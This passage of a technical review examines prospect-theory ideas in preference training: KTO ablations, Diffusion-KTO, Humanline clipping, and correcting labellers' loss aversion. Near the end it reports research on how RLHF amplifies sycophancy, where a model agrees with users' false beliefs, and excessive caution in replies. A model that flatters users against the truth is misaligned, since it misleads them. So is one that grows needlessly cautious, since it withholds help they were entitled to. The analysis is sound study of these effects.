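| KTO with undesirable examples weighted 4 to 3 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| KTO with desirable examples weighted 4 to 3 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
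| KTO with desirable examples weighted 2 to 1 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Removing the reference point lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BIG-Bench Hard. Every GSM8K score here is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 problems. If so, the GSM8K drop amounts to eight problems, which could easily be chance. Removing the reference point made almost no difference on two broader tests, one of general knowledge and one of writing code.

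The curve mattered more. Replacing KTO's S-shaped curve with DPO's lowered the GSM8K score by 11.0 points, removing most of KTO's advantage over DPO, and the BIG-Bench Hard score by 9.4 points, removing all of it. DPO's curve is more loss-averse, so KTO's seems to help because it levels off for losses as well as gains.

A straight line, which represents a person who is neutral about risk, reduced the BIG-Bench Hard score to 6.1. This test changed both the attitude to risk and the limit on how far one example can change the model, so it does not prove that a loss must copy human attitudes to risk. With a straight line, the loss has no lower limit. Training can always reduce it further by making an undesirable answer less likely, long after the model has stopped writing that answer, and this can damage other abilities.

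Weighting undesirable examples twice as heavily as desirable ones, which is close to average human loss aversion (λ = 1.955), cut the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 30.5. Extra weight on desirable examples also did harm, and on GSM8K doubling their weight was worse than doubling the weight on undesirable ones. Equal weights were best on both tests. The recommended range, which favours desirable examples by up to 50%, came partly from other data. In experiments with unequal numbers of labels, a total weight of 4 to 3 in favour of desirable examples worked best on the three original collections, while equal totals worked best on UltraFeedback. The best ratio seems to depend on the dataset, and it was not close to human loss aversion in any of these results.

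The table is also hard to explain psychologically because UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI model. A match with the biases of human labellers therefore can't explain why the S-shaped curve did better than DPO's in this experiment. It is unclear whether the AI labeller had similar biases, since the models in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* treated gains and losses differently in their ratings but almost the same in their choices.

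### The same comparison with images

Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) adapted KTO to text-to-image models in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*. These models start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, so the method, Diffusion-KTO, applies the loss to individual steps instead of whole outputs. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion on a public dataset of people's choices between images. They counted an image as desirable if anyone had ever preferred it to another, which gave about 238,000 desirable images and 691,000 undesirable ones.

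Li and colleagues compared three curves because they said it was unclear whether prospect theory's assumptions, apart from the reference point, applied to their setting. The first was DPO's curve, which they called loss-averse. The second was its mirror image, steeper for gains, which represented a risk-seeking person. The third, KTO's S-shaped curve, scored best with an automatic model of human preferences. KTO's curve also beat the most loss-averse option in experiments with text.

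To show how the curves differ, the researchers trained small models to produce points on a plane, where a cluster of desirable points lay near a cluster of undesirable ones. The loss-averse curve pushed the model's output so far from the undesirable cluster that it overshot the desirable one. The risk-seeking curve kept the output close to the desirable points but allowed some bad ones, and the S-shaped curve fell between the two. Li and colleagues attribute the S-shaped curve's success to its tolerance of noisy or contradictory labels, much as Ethayarajh and colleagues did for text.

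The sampling choices were also the opposite of what loss aversion would suggest. The best results came from drawing 80% of training images from the desirable set, though that set made up only about a quarter of the data. Each desirable image was therefore about 12 times as likely to be drawn as each undesirable one.

People preferred Diffusion-KTO's images to Diffusion-DPO's 69% of the time. However, the Diffusion-DPO model was a public release trained by someone else, so the two models may have differed in more than their loss functions. They also scored almost the same on some automatic measures, and on one set of prompts Diffusion-DPO scored slightly higher on two of the five measures.

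### Later comparisons and current uses

Independent results are more mixed than the original ones. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports tests of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, on unfamiliar material after training with five preference methods. In one task, the models learned to summarise Reddit posts and then had to summarise news articles. An AI judge compared their summaries with human-written ones. After the same supervised fine-tuning, Llama trained with DPO won 90% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 58% on news. With KTO, it won 81% and 51%.

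KTO did best on safety when models were trained on comparisons of answers about cybercrime and then tested on prompts about violence. Without prior fine-tuning, 76% of answers from the KTO version of OLMo passed an automatic safety filter, compared with 58% for DPO. But the result depended heavily on whether the model had been fine-tuned before KTO. For Llama, 70.5% of answers passed without fine-tuning, but only 35.5% passed when the model was first fine-tuned on the cybercrime data, little better than the 33% for the untrained base model.

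The training data mattered more than the loss function. When a stronger model wrote the preferred answers for the unfamiliar material, Llama's win rate on news summaries rose to 83% with KTO, 79% with DPO, and 83% with supervised fine-tuning alone, but the summaries became much more alike. Karouzos and colleagues still recommend KTO for safety-critical work without such data.

No method wins consistently in other experiments. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) tested KTO and three other alternatives to DPO on emotional-support conversations. All four worked, and some did better than DPO. In *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), the paper's own method, EXPO, beat KTO on Anthropic's preference comparisons.

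Researchers now often apply KTO to labels that no person supplied. In *MR-ALIGN*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used it to make reasoning models more factual. They asked a model each question with its reasoning switched on and then off, and a program checked both answers. They labelled reasoning desirable if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, and undesirable if it did the opposite. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, KTO was about one point more accurate than supervised fine-tuning on two sets of factual questions, but four points worse on a test of longer answers. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it was nearly eight points worse on one of those sets of questions. Wang and colleagues got better results by keeping the KTO loss and giving more weight to distinctive steps in the reasoning.

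*SeaPO*, which trains models to avoid specific kinds of error, uses KTO because it needs no matched pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same practical reason. It also says that a thumbs-down should push the model harder than a thumbs-up because people feel losses more strongly, but it sets both weights to 1.0 by default. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the two numbers more plainly, as weights on winning and losing responses. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), presents KTO beside DPO as one of several standard ways to train on feedback without a separate reward model.

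### Safe control

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, from December 2025, adapts the human-aware family to simulated robots and vehicles. Its method, PreSa, learns from comparisons showing which of two short stretches of behaviour does the task better, and from labels marking each stretch as safe or unsafe. A KTO-style loss on the safety labels acts as a constraint, requiring the average probability of classifying a stretch correctly to stay above a threshold. The reference point is the average score of all stretches in the data. A stretch scores higher if the trained agent is more likely than the reference agent to act that way.

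In most of the experiments, the labels came from the simulator's record of rewards and costs. On ten representative navigation and movement tasks, PreSa's average cost was 0.78, and a cost below 1 counts as safe. A method that first learned separate models of reward and cost averaged 1.5. Average rewards were similar, at 0.22 for PreSa and 0.24 for the other method. On four tasks with simulated balls and drones, PreSa was again much safer, with a cost of 0.29 against 1.71, but it earned about half as much reward as the other method.

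In a small test with human feedback on two driving tasks, people judged 85% of PreSa's driving safe, compared with 77% for a method trained on a single overall preference. This supports asking about safety separately, but the two methods also used different training losses, so the test can't isolate the effect of the human-aware part. A KTO-style loss alone, which marked behaviour desirable only if it was both safe and preferred, produced simulated agents that were mostly safe but earned almost no reward.

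The paper attributes its two weights to loss aversion. The researchers set them from the numbers of safe and unsafe examples and a ratio the developer chose, so they did not need to measure a person's λ. A simulator supplied most of the labels, so loss-averse labellers cannot explain most of the results.

### Explanations without loss aversion

The curve results fit the explanation that KTO's bounded loss limits the damage from wrong labels. Nishimori and colleagues used the same principle in a method for paired data that is not based on psychology. They found that it helped with noisy labels both in an artificial test with digit images and in language model training. *FocalPO* (2025) likewise reduces the influence of pairs that are hard for the model to rank. It adapts a loss from computer vision that instead concentrates training on hard examples.

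Robustness to wrong labels does not guarantee robustness to loss aversion. In Nishimori and colleagues' proof, labellers reverse correct labels at a fixed rate, which can differ between the two directions. But a labeller who uses one answer as the reference point makes more errors when the other answer is much better in one quality and much worse in another. A model trained with a bounded loss could therefore tolerate careless labelling and still learn to undervalue answers that trade one quality for another.

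KTO's weights can also be explained without loss aversion. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (2025) treats KTO as a classifier that separates aligned answers from unaligned ones, and people who train classifiers routinely give more weight to the rarer class. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this when they weighted the remaining desirable examples 13 times as heavily as the undesirable ones. Loss aversion would give the undesirable examples more weight.

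Learning rates, which set the size of each training step, complicate every comparison. KTO usually works best at 2 to 10 times the rate that suits DPO. For models with about 8 billion parameters, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 0.000005 for KTO, compared with a standard 0.0000005 for DPO. But most of their experiments used DPO's rate for both methods, which if anything put KTO at a disadvantage. The emotional-support study also kept DPO's general settings and adjusted only those specific to each method, so it may have undertrained KTO. Comparisons could also be biased in KTO's favor. *Explicit Preference Optimization* points out that KTO has an extra setting to tune, and a method with more settings has more chances to do well on a benchmark.

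These explanations can all be true at once, and none of them requires anyone to be loss-averse. Noise is consistent with the advantage of the S-shaped curve, class balance explains the weights, and learning rates could enlarge or hide differences between methods.

### What a decisive experiment would need

Even if the loss-averse weights had produced a higher benchmark score, that would not have shown that the labellers were loss-averse. GSM8K measures whether a model gets sums right, and a loss function can improve arithmetic for reasons unrelated to the people who labelled the data. Similarly, if extra weight on undesirable examples made a model less toxic, the likely reason would be that toxic answers harm the developer, and the labellers could still have given good and bad answers equal weight.

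An experiment that varied the labellers and the training loss separately would decide between the explanations, because they predict different results. Researchers would first measure each labeller's loss aversion, λ, for example by swapping which answer is the current version and which is the proposed replacement. They would then train models on labels from strongly loss-averse people, from people with a λ near 1, and from a program that makes random errors at a known rate. Every group would label the same answers, and every training loss would get its own learning rate, the same amount of tuning and several training runs. The labellers would then judge the trained models' answers.

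| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The loss matches the labellers' loss aversion | The best weight on undesirable examples rises with the labellers' λ |
| A bounded loss resists wrong labels | KTO's lead over DPO grows with the error rate, whether people or a program make the errors |
| The weights correct an imbalance | The best weights follow the numbers of good and bad labels, whoever gives them |
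| The methods need different learning rates | The lead shrinks once each method has its own best rate |

Measuring λ separately is essential because loss-averse approvals can look like ordinary mistakes. When judging single answers, a labeller with a λ of 2.25 and a choice sharpness of 1 would approve 73% of answers one point above their standard and 10% of answers one point below it. A labeller with no loss aversion who wrongly rejected 27% of good answers and wrongly approved 10% of bad ones would approve answers at the same rates, so no training loss could distinguish the two labellers from these labels alone.

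Another experiment could test the curve without recruiting anyone. Researchers could replace KTO's logistic curve with Tversky and Kahneman's original curve, smoothed near the reference point to keep training stable, and set λ to 1 so that only the shape differed. The original curve describes human choices better but hardly levels off. It should do at least as well if KTO works because its curve resembles human judgement, but should fail in much the same way as the straight line if KTO works because it limits the influence of each example.

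## Probability weighting in training objectives

KTO uses a value function from prospect theory but leaves probabilities undistorted. Other training objectives do distort them. Researchers in reinforcement learning have trained simulated agents on the complete 1992 version of prospect theory. Humanline, a later method for language models, treats a common technique for stabilising training as a form of human probability weighting.

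### How ranked outcomes get their weights

With the median γ of 0.61 for gains, the 1992 weighting function treats a 5% chance as about 13%. In a gamble with several outcomes, the theory ranks the gains from best to worst and applies the function to each one's cumulative chance, which is the chance of doing at least that well. A gain's weight is its distorted cumulative chance minus that of the next better gain.

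| Outcome | Probability | Chance of this or better | Distorted chance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 30 points | 45% | 50% | 42% | 29% |
| 20 points | 45% | 95% | 79% | 37% |
| 10 points | 5% | 100% | 100% | 21% |

The weights replace the probabilities and still add up to one, but the best and worst outcomes count for more and the middle two for less. If each outcome's value equals its points, the gamble is worth 31.4 instead of its average of 28. For losses, the ranking starts from the worst outcome.

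In cumulative prospect theory, an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as its probability, so a rare outcome does not always get extra weight. *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth, Jie and colleagues, 2015) uses an example gamble with 20 equally likely outcomes, evenly spaced from −10 to 180. If each 5% chance counted separately as 13%, as in the 1979 version of the theory, the weights would total 263% and the gamble would be worth about 224, more than its maximum payout. With cumulative weights, the top outcome of 180 counts as 13%, but an outcome of 100 counts as only 2.5%, half its real probability.

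### Agents trained on the full theory

A standard reinforcement-learning agent maximises its average total reward. Prashanth and colleagues, who were the first to combine this kind of learning with cumulative prospect theory, replaced the average with

value = ∫ w₊( P(u₊(X) > z) ) dz − ∫ w₋( P(u₋(X) > z) ) dz

Here X is the total reward, u₊ is the value of a gain, u₋ is the size of a loss after multiplying by λ, and both integrals run from zero upwards. The integrals produce the same ranked weights as the table. If the weighting functions leave probabilities unchanged and u₊ and u₋ equal the unadjusted sizes of gains and losses, the formula reduces to the ordinary average.

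Many reinforcement-learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a position as the immediate reward plus the average value of the positions that may follow. This works because an average of averages is the overall average. Distorted probabilities don't combine in this way. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of reaching a second stage, where it has a 10% chance of winning 100 points. Its overall chance of winning is 5%, which counts as 13.2%, so the prospect is worth 13.2 points. If the agent works backwards instead, the 10% chance counts as 18.6%, so the second stage is worth 18.6 points. The 50% chance of reaching that stage counts as 42%, so the prospect is worth 7.8 points.

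Weighting losses more heavily than gains causes a similar problem. An agent that loses 10 points and then wins them back has a total of zero, but valuing each step separately with a λ of 2.25 would give −12.5. In 2021, Bhaskar Ramasubramanian and colleagues kept the recursion by adding up prospect-theory values period by period, but this changes the objective to one that suits someone who reacts to each period's result rather than to the total.

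Without the recursion, an algorithm has to estimate the value from complete runs. Prashanth and colleagues sort the total rewards from a batch of runs and weight each one by its rank, so that with 20 runs the best run counts for roughly 13% of the estimate instead of 5%. The estimate depends heavily on a few extreme runs, so it takes many runs to make it accurate. Halving the error of an ordinary average takes four times as many runs, while guaranteeing the same improvement with their method takes nearly ten times as many if the weighting function is as steep at the ends as the 1992 one.

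To improve the agent, the algorithm nudged all the agent's parameters at once in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compared the two estimated values. The test used simulated traffic lights, with the delay under fixed-time lights as the reference point and the 1992 medians for the other prospect-theory parameters. The controller trained on the full theory achieved the highest prospect-theory value, followed by one trained without probability weighting and one trained on average delay. The first controller was trained on this same value, so the result shows that the algorithm works, but the study did not test whether the traffic felt better to drivers.

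Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a more direct way to improve the agent. In the simplest standard method, the algorithm makes the actions in a run more likely in proportion to the total reward that followed. Lepel and Barakat prove that the same update works for prospect theory if an adjusted number replaces the reward. For gains taken at face value, the adjusted number is

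φ(R) = ∫ w′( share of runs that earn more than z ) dz, from 0 to R

where w′ is the slope of the weighting function. Each point of reward counts according to how many runs get beyond it. With γ at 0.61, a point that half the runs exceed counts as 0.51. A point that only 5% exceed counts as 1.35, and one that 95% exceed counts as 2.05. The agent therefore learns most from what separates its very worst and very best runs from the rest.

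The algorithm estimates these shares by sorting a second batch of runs, which adds little computation. It scaled better than the method of random nudges in grid worlds of increasing size. The slope of the 1992 function is infinite at both ends, so the guarantees require a version with the ends trimmed. They also ensure only that the agent will settle on a policy that small changes don't improve, which may not be the best one.

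In one of Lepel and Barakat's experiments, agents chose between a sure 2 points and an even chance of 5 or nothing, and then between the same amounts as losses. Lepel and Barakat's agent took the sure gain but gambled over losses, as people often do. An ordinary agent gambled over gains, and one with a standard aversion to risk took the sure option in both cases. Diminishing sensitivity alone explains the result. With their exponent of 0.6, 2 points have a value of 1.52 and an even chance of 5 has a value of 1.31, without any probability weighting. With the 1992 exponent of 0.88, the agent would have needed probability weighting to prefer the sure gain.

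### Policies that keep count and toss coins

An agent that maximises average reward can ignore its past rewards, because they don't affect which action is best now. Under prospect theory, the best action may depend on whether the agent is ahead of or behind its reference point. Lepel and Barakat prove that such an agent needs to know only its position, the time and its running total of rewards.

The best policy may also need to be random. In their proof, action A earns 1 point for certain, and action B earns 1.5 points or nothing with equal chances. The value is 1.00 for always choosing A, 1.08 for always choosing B, and 1.19 for choosing B 20% of the time and A otherwise. The mixture has the highest value because the weighting function treats its 10% chance of earning 1.5 points as 50% and its 90% chance of earning at least 1 point as 94%.

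An agent that reconsidered after tossing its coin would not stick to this policy. If the coin picked A, the agent would compare a sure 1.00 with a gamble now worth 1.08 and switch to B. The mixture is best only for an agent that judges the whole policy in advance. This is another consequence of losing the recursion. The example also depends on its unusual weighting function. With the 1992 function, always choosing A would beat any mixture of the two actions.

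### Objectives that guard against the worst outcomes

A common alternative to prospect theory for developers who want a cautious system is conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. For the gamble in the first table, the average over the worst half is 19 points. Raising the top prize from 100 to 1,000 points would add 45 to the gamble's ordinary average and 118 to its prospect-theory value, again taking points at face value, but would not change the average of the worst half. This objective has no reference point, and rare good outcomes cannot lead a system trained on it to gamble.

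Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, apply such measures to language models. They build on a method in which a model learns to write answers that people would prefer to its other answers. Suppose one answer wins 60% of the time against every alternative, while another wins 90% against half of them and 30% against the rest. Their average win rates are equal, but over the worst half of the alternatives the first scores 60% and the second 30%. Horwitz and colleagues report better safety results with no significant drop in the average win rate. They chose caution as a goal, so their method needs no theory of how labellers perceive risk.

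### Why fresh answers might match perception

Humanline, a paper by Liu and colleagues at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, proposes that probability weighting explains why online training usually produces better language models than offline training. In online training, the model writes new answers as it learns, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them. In offline training, which is much faster, the model learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models.

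Prospect theory can be applied to a model's answers by assuming that people have an impression of how likely the model is to produce each one, and that this impression distorts the true probabilities as it does in gambles. The outcome people rank is an answer's implied reward. A model's usefulness to a person is the sum of each answer's value multiplied by its perceived probability. Ideally, training would draw answers according to those perceived probabilities. Answers newly sampled from the model being trained follow its true probabilities, which are at least close to the perceived ones, whereas answers from a better or worse model may be much further off.

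The formal part of the argument is a bound:

difference in usefulness ≤ largest value × √( 2 × KL(perceived, sampled) )

If the training answers closely match perception, the result must therefore be nearly right. But the bound doesn't imply that a poorer match gives a worse result, and it can be very loose. In the first table, the divergence between the weights and the true probabilities is 0.22. The bound would allow the distorted and undistorted values of the gamble to differ by up to 67 points, but they differ by only 3.4. Liu and colleagues use sketched curves, not measurements, to illustrate the mismatch between offline data and human perception.

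### From perception to clipping

To imitate perceived probabilities with answers from any source, Liu and colleagues adapt rejection sampling, a standard way of turning draws from one distribution into draws from another by discarding some of them. Their rule discards a token if

π(token) / π_ref(token) < M × B

where M is an upper limit on the ratio and B is a random number between 0 and 1. In ordinary rejection sampling every value of B is equally likely. Here B follows a Beta distribution with parameters γ and 1, which favours lower values when γ is below 1. A token whose ratio is a tenth of the limit survives 10% of the time under the ordinary rule and 25% of the time with γ at 0.61.

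The derivation simplifies prospect theory by assuming that almost no probability lies beyond the answer being weighted, so each answer counts as extreme and its weight is w(p). For a long answer with a tiny probability, w(p) is close to p^γ, which splits into one factor per token. The assumption is reasonable for the very best and very worst answers, but it can't hold for typical ones. It also removes the rank dependence that distinguishes the 1992 theory from the 1979 version, in which a rare outcome gains weight wherever it ranks.

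The rule also fails to produce the intended weights. Suppose the current and reference models both give the next word a 90% probability of being "yes" and a 10% probability of being "no". Raising these probabilities to the power of 0.61 and rescaling gives 79% and 21%, so the rarer word gains weight. But the ratio in the rule is 1 for both words, so the rule keeps them equally often and the split stays at 90 to 10. The proof also applies γ to the reference model's probabilities, although the tokens are sampled from that model without distortion. The rule therefore produces a blend of the two models, with no distortion when they are identical.

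In the version meant for training, rejected tokens stay in the text but have no influence on the update. A second test discards tokens whose ratio is too high, and each test has its own Beta distribution. Liu and colleagues prove that clipping, which limits how far one PPO update can change a token's probability, is a special case. As both parameters of a Beta distribution grow without limit in a fixed proportion, B approaches a constant. The two tests then keep every token whose ratio lies within a fixed range, such as 0.8 to 1.2.

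This result is mathematically correct, but it doesn't show that clipping resembles human perception. In the rule based on human weighting, the first parameter is γ, which is at most 1, and the second is exactly 1. Clipping appears only when both parameters go to infinity, and that limit doesn't depend on γ. The theorem shows that a flexible family of rules includes both clipping and a rule derived from prospect theory, but their parameter values are far apart.

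### The recipe and its results

The practical method makes two changes to DPO, KTO or GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a simpler relative of PPO that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. The first change, syncing, copies the current model's weights into the reference model every k steps, just before an update. When k is 1, the reference model stays one update behind.

The second change clips each token's ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before it enters the loss, which limits the token's implied reward, the logarithm of that ratio, to between −1.5 and 1.5 nats. If three tokens have implied rewards of 0.4, −2.3 and 3.0 nats, their total falls from 1.1 to 0.4, and only the first token affects the update. PPO and GRPO normally clip inside the loss, where the unclipped ratio can still have an effect.

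Liu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions, using the same prompts and reward model for the online and offline data. GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives win rates in per cent, adjusted for answer length, with unadjusted rates in brackets.

| Method | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 (14.1) | 22.2 (14.7) | 22.5 (19.5) |
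| DPO | 18.1 (16.1) | 24.8 (20.2) | 25.0 (23.0) |
| GRPO | 15.5 (12.6) | 25.2 (18.1) | 25.1 (18.8) |

On the adjusted measure, online training was 1.3 to 1.6 times as successful as offline training, and Humanline closed the gap for all three methods. The unadjusted rates are less favourable to Humanline. With KTO, it barely improved on offline training, partly because its answers were about a fifth shorter than those from online training. In a test of DPO with the larger Gemma2-27B, Humanline scored 67% against online training's 66% on the adjusted measure, but 61% against 74% on the unadjusted one.

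That result also required good data. With answers from a different model, the adjusted win rate was only 56%. Liu and colleagues found that offline data worked poorly if the starting model assigned the answers very low probability. They present the match with online training as an empirical regularity, not a guarantee.

The mathematics experiment used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on problems whose solutions a program could check. Normal online training generated new solutions at every step. When training instead generated 64 times as many solutions every 64 steps, ordinary GRPO did significantly worse, but the Humanline version reached the same accuracy as online training, 0.593. The Humanline version needed less frequent syncing, every 12 to 24 steps, because syncing at every step made training collapse.

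Offline GRPO with Humanline was also over six times faster than online GRPO on the instruction-following task. Compared with plain offline GRPO, it took about twice as long, while online GRPO took more than 12 times as long. However, the online system paused training while the model generated text, so companies that run the two at the same time would save less time by switching to Humanline.

### Whether perception explains the results

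Syncing accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, the Humanline version did no better than offline training. Syncing without clipping closed much but not all of the gap. Yet syncing has little to do with probability weighting. Liu and colleagues justify it by saying that the standard for judging a model should change as the model does, which is an argument about reference points.

Syncing could also help for a reason unrelated to people. In ordinary DPO, a preference stops changing the model once the preferred answer has a large enough lead, measured against a fixed reference model. If the reference model follows the trained one, the lead is always measured against a recent version, so the same preference can keep changing the model. The penalty then limits how far the model moves in each step rather than its total distance from where it started. The details of syncing matter, though.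 Liu and colleagues found that an earlier scheme, which synced after the update once every 1,024 steps, worked much worse.

The clipping results aren't evidence for a human-like distortion of probabilities either. Clipping doesn't use γ, but it performed as well as the random rejection rule, which does. The clipping range also made little difference. In five versions of DPO with different limits, adjusted win rates ran from 22.6% to 24.8%, with standard errors of about 1.3 points. Liu and colleagues describe the clipping as asymmetric, but the limits they recommend are symmetric on the logarithmic scale.

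No part of the study measured how people perceive a model's probabilities. A reward model supplied the instruction-following labels, another model judged the results, and the shape of the distortion came from gambles over money. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the last point, but reply that measuring perception over the vast number of possible answers is intractable and that their main aim is to improve training. In Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It’s a Little Bit Human*, Ethayarajh adds that the distortion is "systematic—not random" and has a consistent shape across people. This supports using a single curve for gambles, but doesn't show that the same curve applies to text.

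Researchers could roughly measure probability weighting by showing people 20 answers from a model, asking how many of its next 100 answers would be excellent, ordinary or terrible, and comparing the estimates with the true rates. They would also need to ask which of two models people would choose, because prospect theory predicts that people give the two extremes too much weight in decisions, and they could do this even if their estimates were accurate.

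The mathematics results are the hardest to explain by perception, because a program scored each solution, mainly on whether the answer was correct and less on its format. Liu and colleagues suggest that perception may still matter because the reasoning is written in language, a human abstraction. But a training algorithm can transform probabilities without human involvement. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that several methods for training on checkable problems maximise an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer. For one method, the function is close to a logarithm, so raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% counts about as much as raising it from 40% to 80%. This extra weight on rare successes comes from how the algorithm selects its training examples.

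Large-scale training has since adopted similar clipping. Ethayarajh told Chicago Booth that GLM-5, a Chinese coding model, combines online and Humanline training on data from a slightly older version of the model. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes a rule that masks tokens whose probability has moved too far in either direction since the model generated them. It gives engineering reasons for the rule, saying that it avoids tracking older versions of the model and makes training more stable. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also clips in both directions to correct for changes in the model since it generated its training data, and reports stable training over thousands of steps.

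Online training uses fresh data, so it offers a way to compare these explanations. Clipping and syncing should add almost nothing to it if they only compensate for old data, but they should still help if they imitate perception, because fresh answers follow the model's true probabilities and not the perceived ones. Adding Humanline to online training raised adjusted win rates by 0.3 points for KTO, 1.1 for GRPO and 1.9 for DPO. Liu and colleagues expected small gains, reasoning that fresh answers are already close to what people perceive, but gains of this size are also compatible with no effect.

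## Reproducing, correcting or avoiding the bias

If labellers turn out to be loss-averse, a developer could train on their labels as they stand, or work out what they would have chosen without loss aversion and train on that. The developer could also change the labelling task so that it evokes less loss aversion.

The two medical replies from earlier sections show how different the resulting models could be. Reply A is two points more helpful, and reply B is one point more cautious. If labellers have a λ of 2.25 and take B as their reference point, perhaps because chatbots usually answer cautiously, they choose A 44% of the time, compared with 73% without loss aversion.

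Suppose the developer asks the same labellers to reconsider, with the bolder reply presented as the usual one, and make a final choice. Half of them decide that they were too attached to the familiar reply and now choose as neutral labellers would. The other half remain cautious. Together, the labellers choose the bolder reply 58% of the time. The table shows what a model would learn in each case, with β at 0.5 and a reference model that gives the two replies equal probability.

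| Aim | Support for the bolder reply | How often the trained model writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the labels | 44% | 38% |
| Correct for loss aversion | 73% | 88% |
| Collect new labels | 58% | 66% |

Developers can use the same labels to reproduce the bias or to correct it. The choice depends on whether the extra weight labellers give to missing caution is part of what they want, and collecting more labels of the same kind would not show whether it is.

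### Reproducing the labels

Training on unaltered labels is usually not neutral, because a model rarely reproduces the proportions in its labels. With β at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the model in the example would write the bolder reply only 8% of the time, even though labellers preferred the other reply by just a small margin.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives an exact formula for this effect. The paper is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but its first theorem covers any behaviour, including excessive caution. If a model writes cautious replies with probability p before training, ideal training changes that probability by

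p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / m

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over cautious replies, m₀ is the same average over the other replies, and m is the average over all of them. The change depends on the model's earlier habits as well as on the labels. With β at 0.1 and a reward gap of 0.25, as in the example, a model that starts with 50% cautious replies ends with 92%, while one that starts with 1% ends with 11%.

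Because these averages are exponential, a few replies with very high rewards can outweigh all the others. Suppose every bolder reply has a reward of 0, while 99% of cautious replies have a reward of −0.1 and the remaining 1% have a reward of 1. Cautious replies then have a lower mean reward, and gentle training, with β at 10, makes them slightly less common. But with the same rewards and β at 0.1, training raises a model's share of cautious replies from 50% to over 99%.

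A system that writes several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one also amplifies a bias, but in this case only the order of the scores matters. If half of a model's replies are cautious and each scores slightly above every bolder one, the best of four replies will be cautious 94% of the time.

The experiments in the paper cover only sycophancy. For each question, the researchers generated 64 answers that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. Keeping the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement with mistakes on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that training amplifies a bias in the reward. It is less certain that the bias came from labellers, because the researchers did not study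 the people whose labels shaped those reward models.

The paper also derives the smallest penalty that would prevent the increase, β × log(m₁/m₀) for each answer with the unwanted behaviour. For the medical replies, this penalty is 0.25, which cancels the cautious reply's lead and returns the model to an even split. A developer has good reason to penalise agreement with a user's false belief, but there is no similar test for when to penalise caution, and a model's habits before training are not obviously the right standard.

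### Correcting the labels

Health economists face a similar problem when they measure how people value illness and treatment. In one standard method, they ask a person to choose between living with an illness and taking a gamble that brings either full health or death. They look for the chance of full health at which the person finds the two options equally attractive. If the person follows expected utility theory, that chance equals the value of life with the illness, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health).

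Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed a way to correct the answers for loss aversion and probability weighting. The illness is the sure option, so people may take it as their reference point and give death extra weight as a loss. Leaving probability weighting aside, the two options are equally attractive when

p × (1 − u) = λ × (1 − p) × u

where p is the chance of full health and u is the value of life with the illness. If u is 0.70 and λ is 2.25, the person will want an 84% chance of full health. A health service that took 0.84 at face value would underestimate the benefit of a cure by nearly half. The correction consists of fitting prospect theory to people's choices, keeping the estimated values of the outcomes, and resetting λ and the probability weights so that they have no effect. In an experiment, it largely removed the discrepancy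 between this question and another that should have given the same values.

The same correction for labels is sensitive to the λ the developer assumes. In the medical example, the log-odds of choosing the bolder reply are −0.25, and the correction adds (λ − 1) × 1, because the bolder reply falls short by one point of caution. A λ of 2.25 raises the log-odds to 1. A developer who assumed 1.31, the lowest of the average estimates from gambling experiments, would raise them to only 0.06, and the trained model would write the bolder reply 53% of the time instead of 88%.

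A developer who collected labels under both reference points would not need to know λ. The log-odds of choosing the bolder reply are 3.5 when it is the reference point and −0.25 when the cautious reply is. Their average is 1.625, or the neutral lead of 1 times (1 + λ)/2. The lead in every other pair grows by the same factor, so one score per answer fits again. In the earlier example, Y and Z would each lead X by 1.625 and tie with each other, as they should. The developer must average the log-odds for each labeller rather than pool the labels, because pooling put Z below Y. The method assumes that λ is the same for every quality. If labellers were more loss-averse about caution than about helpfulness, the averages would still favour caution.

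Any correction can be called paternalistic, because it puts the developer's idea of what people want above what they chose. This objection is strongest when users rate answers to their own questions. Paid labellers usually judge answers meant for someone else, so adjusting their labels does not override the person who will read the reply. Sugden (2022) makes a similar point about health surveys in *Debiasing or regularisation*, arguing that officials have to divide a limited budget between treatments anyway, and that trying to learn what citizens prefer is the opposite of paternalism.

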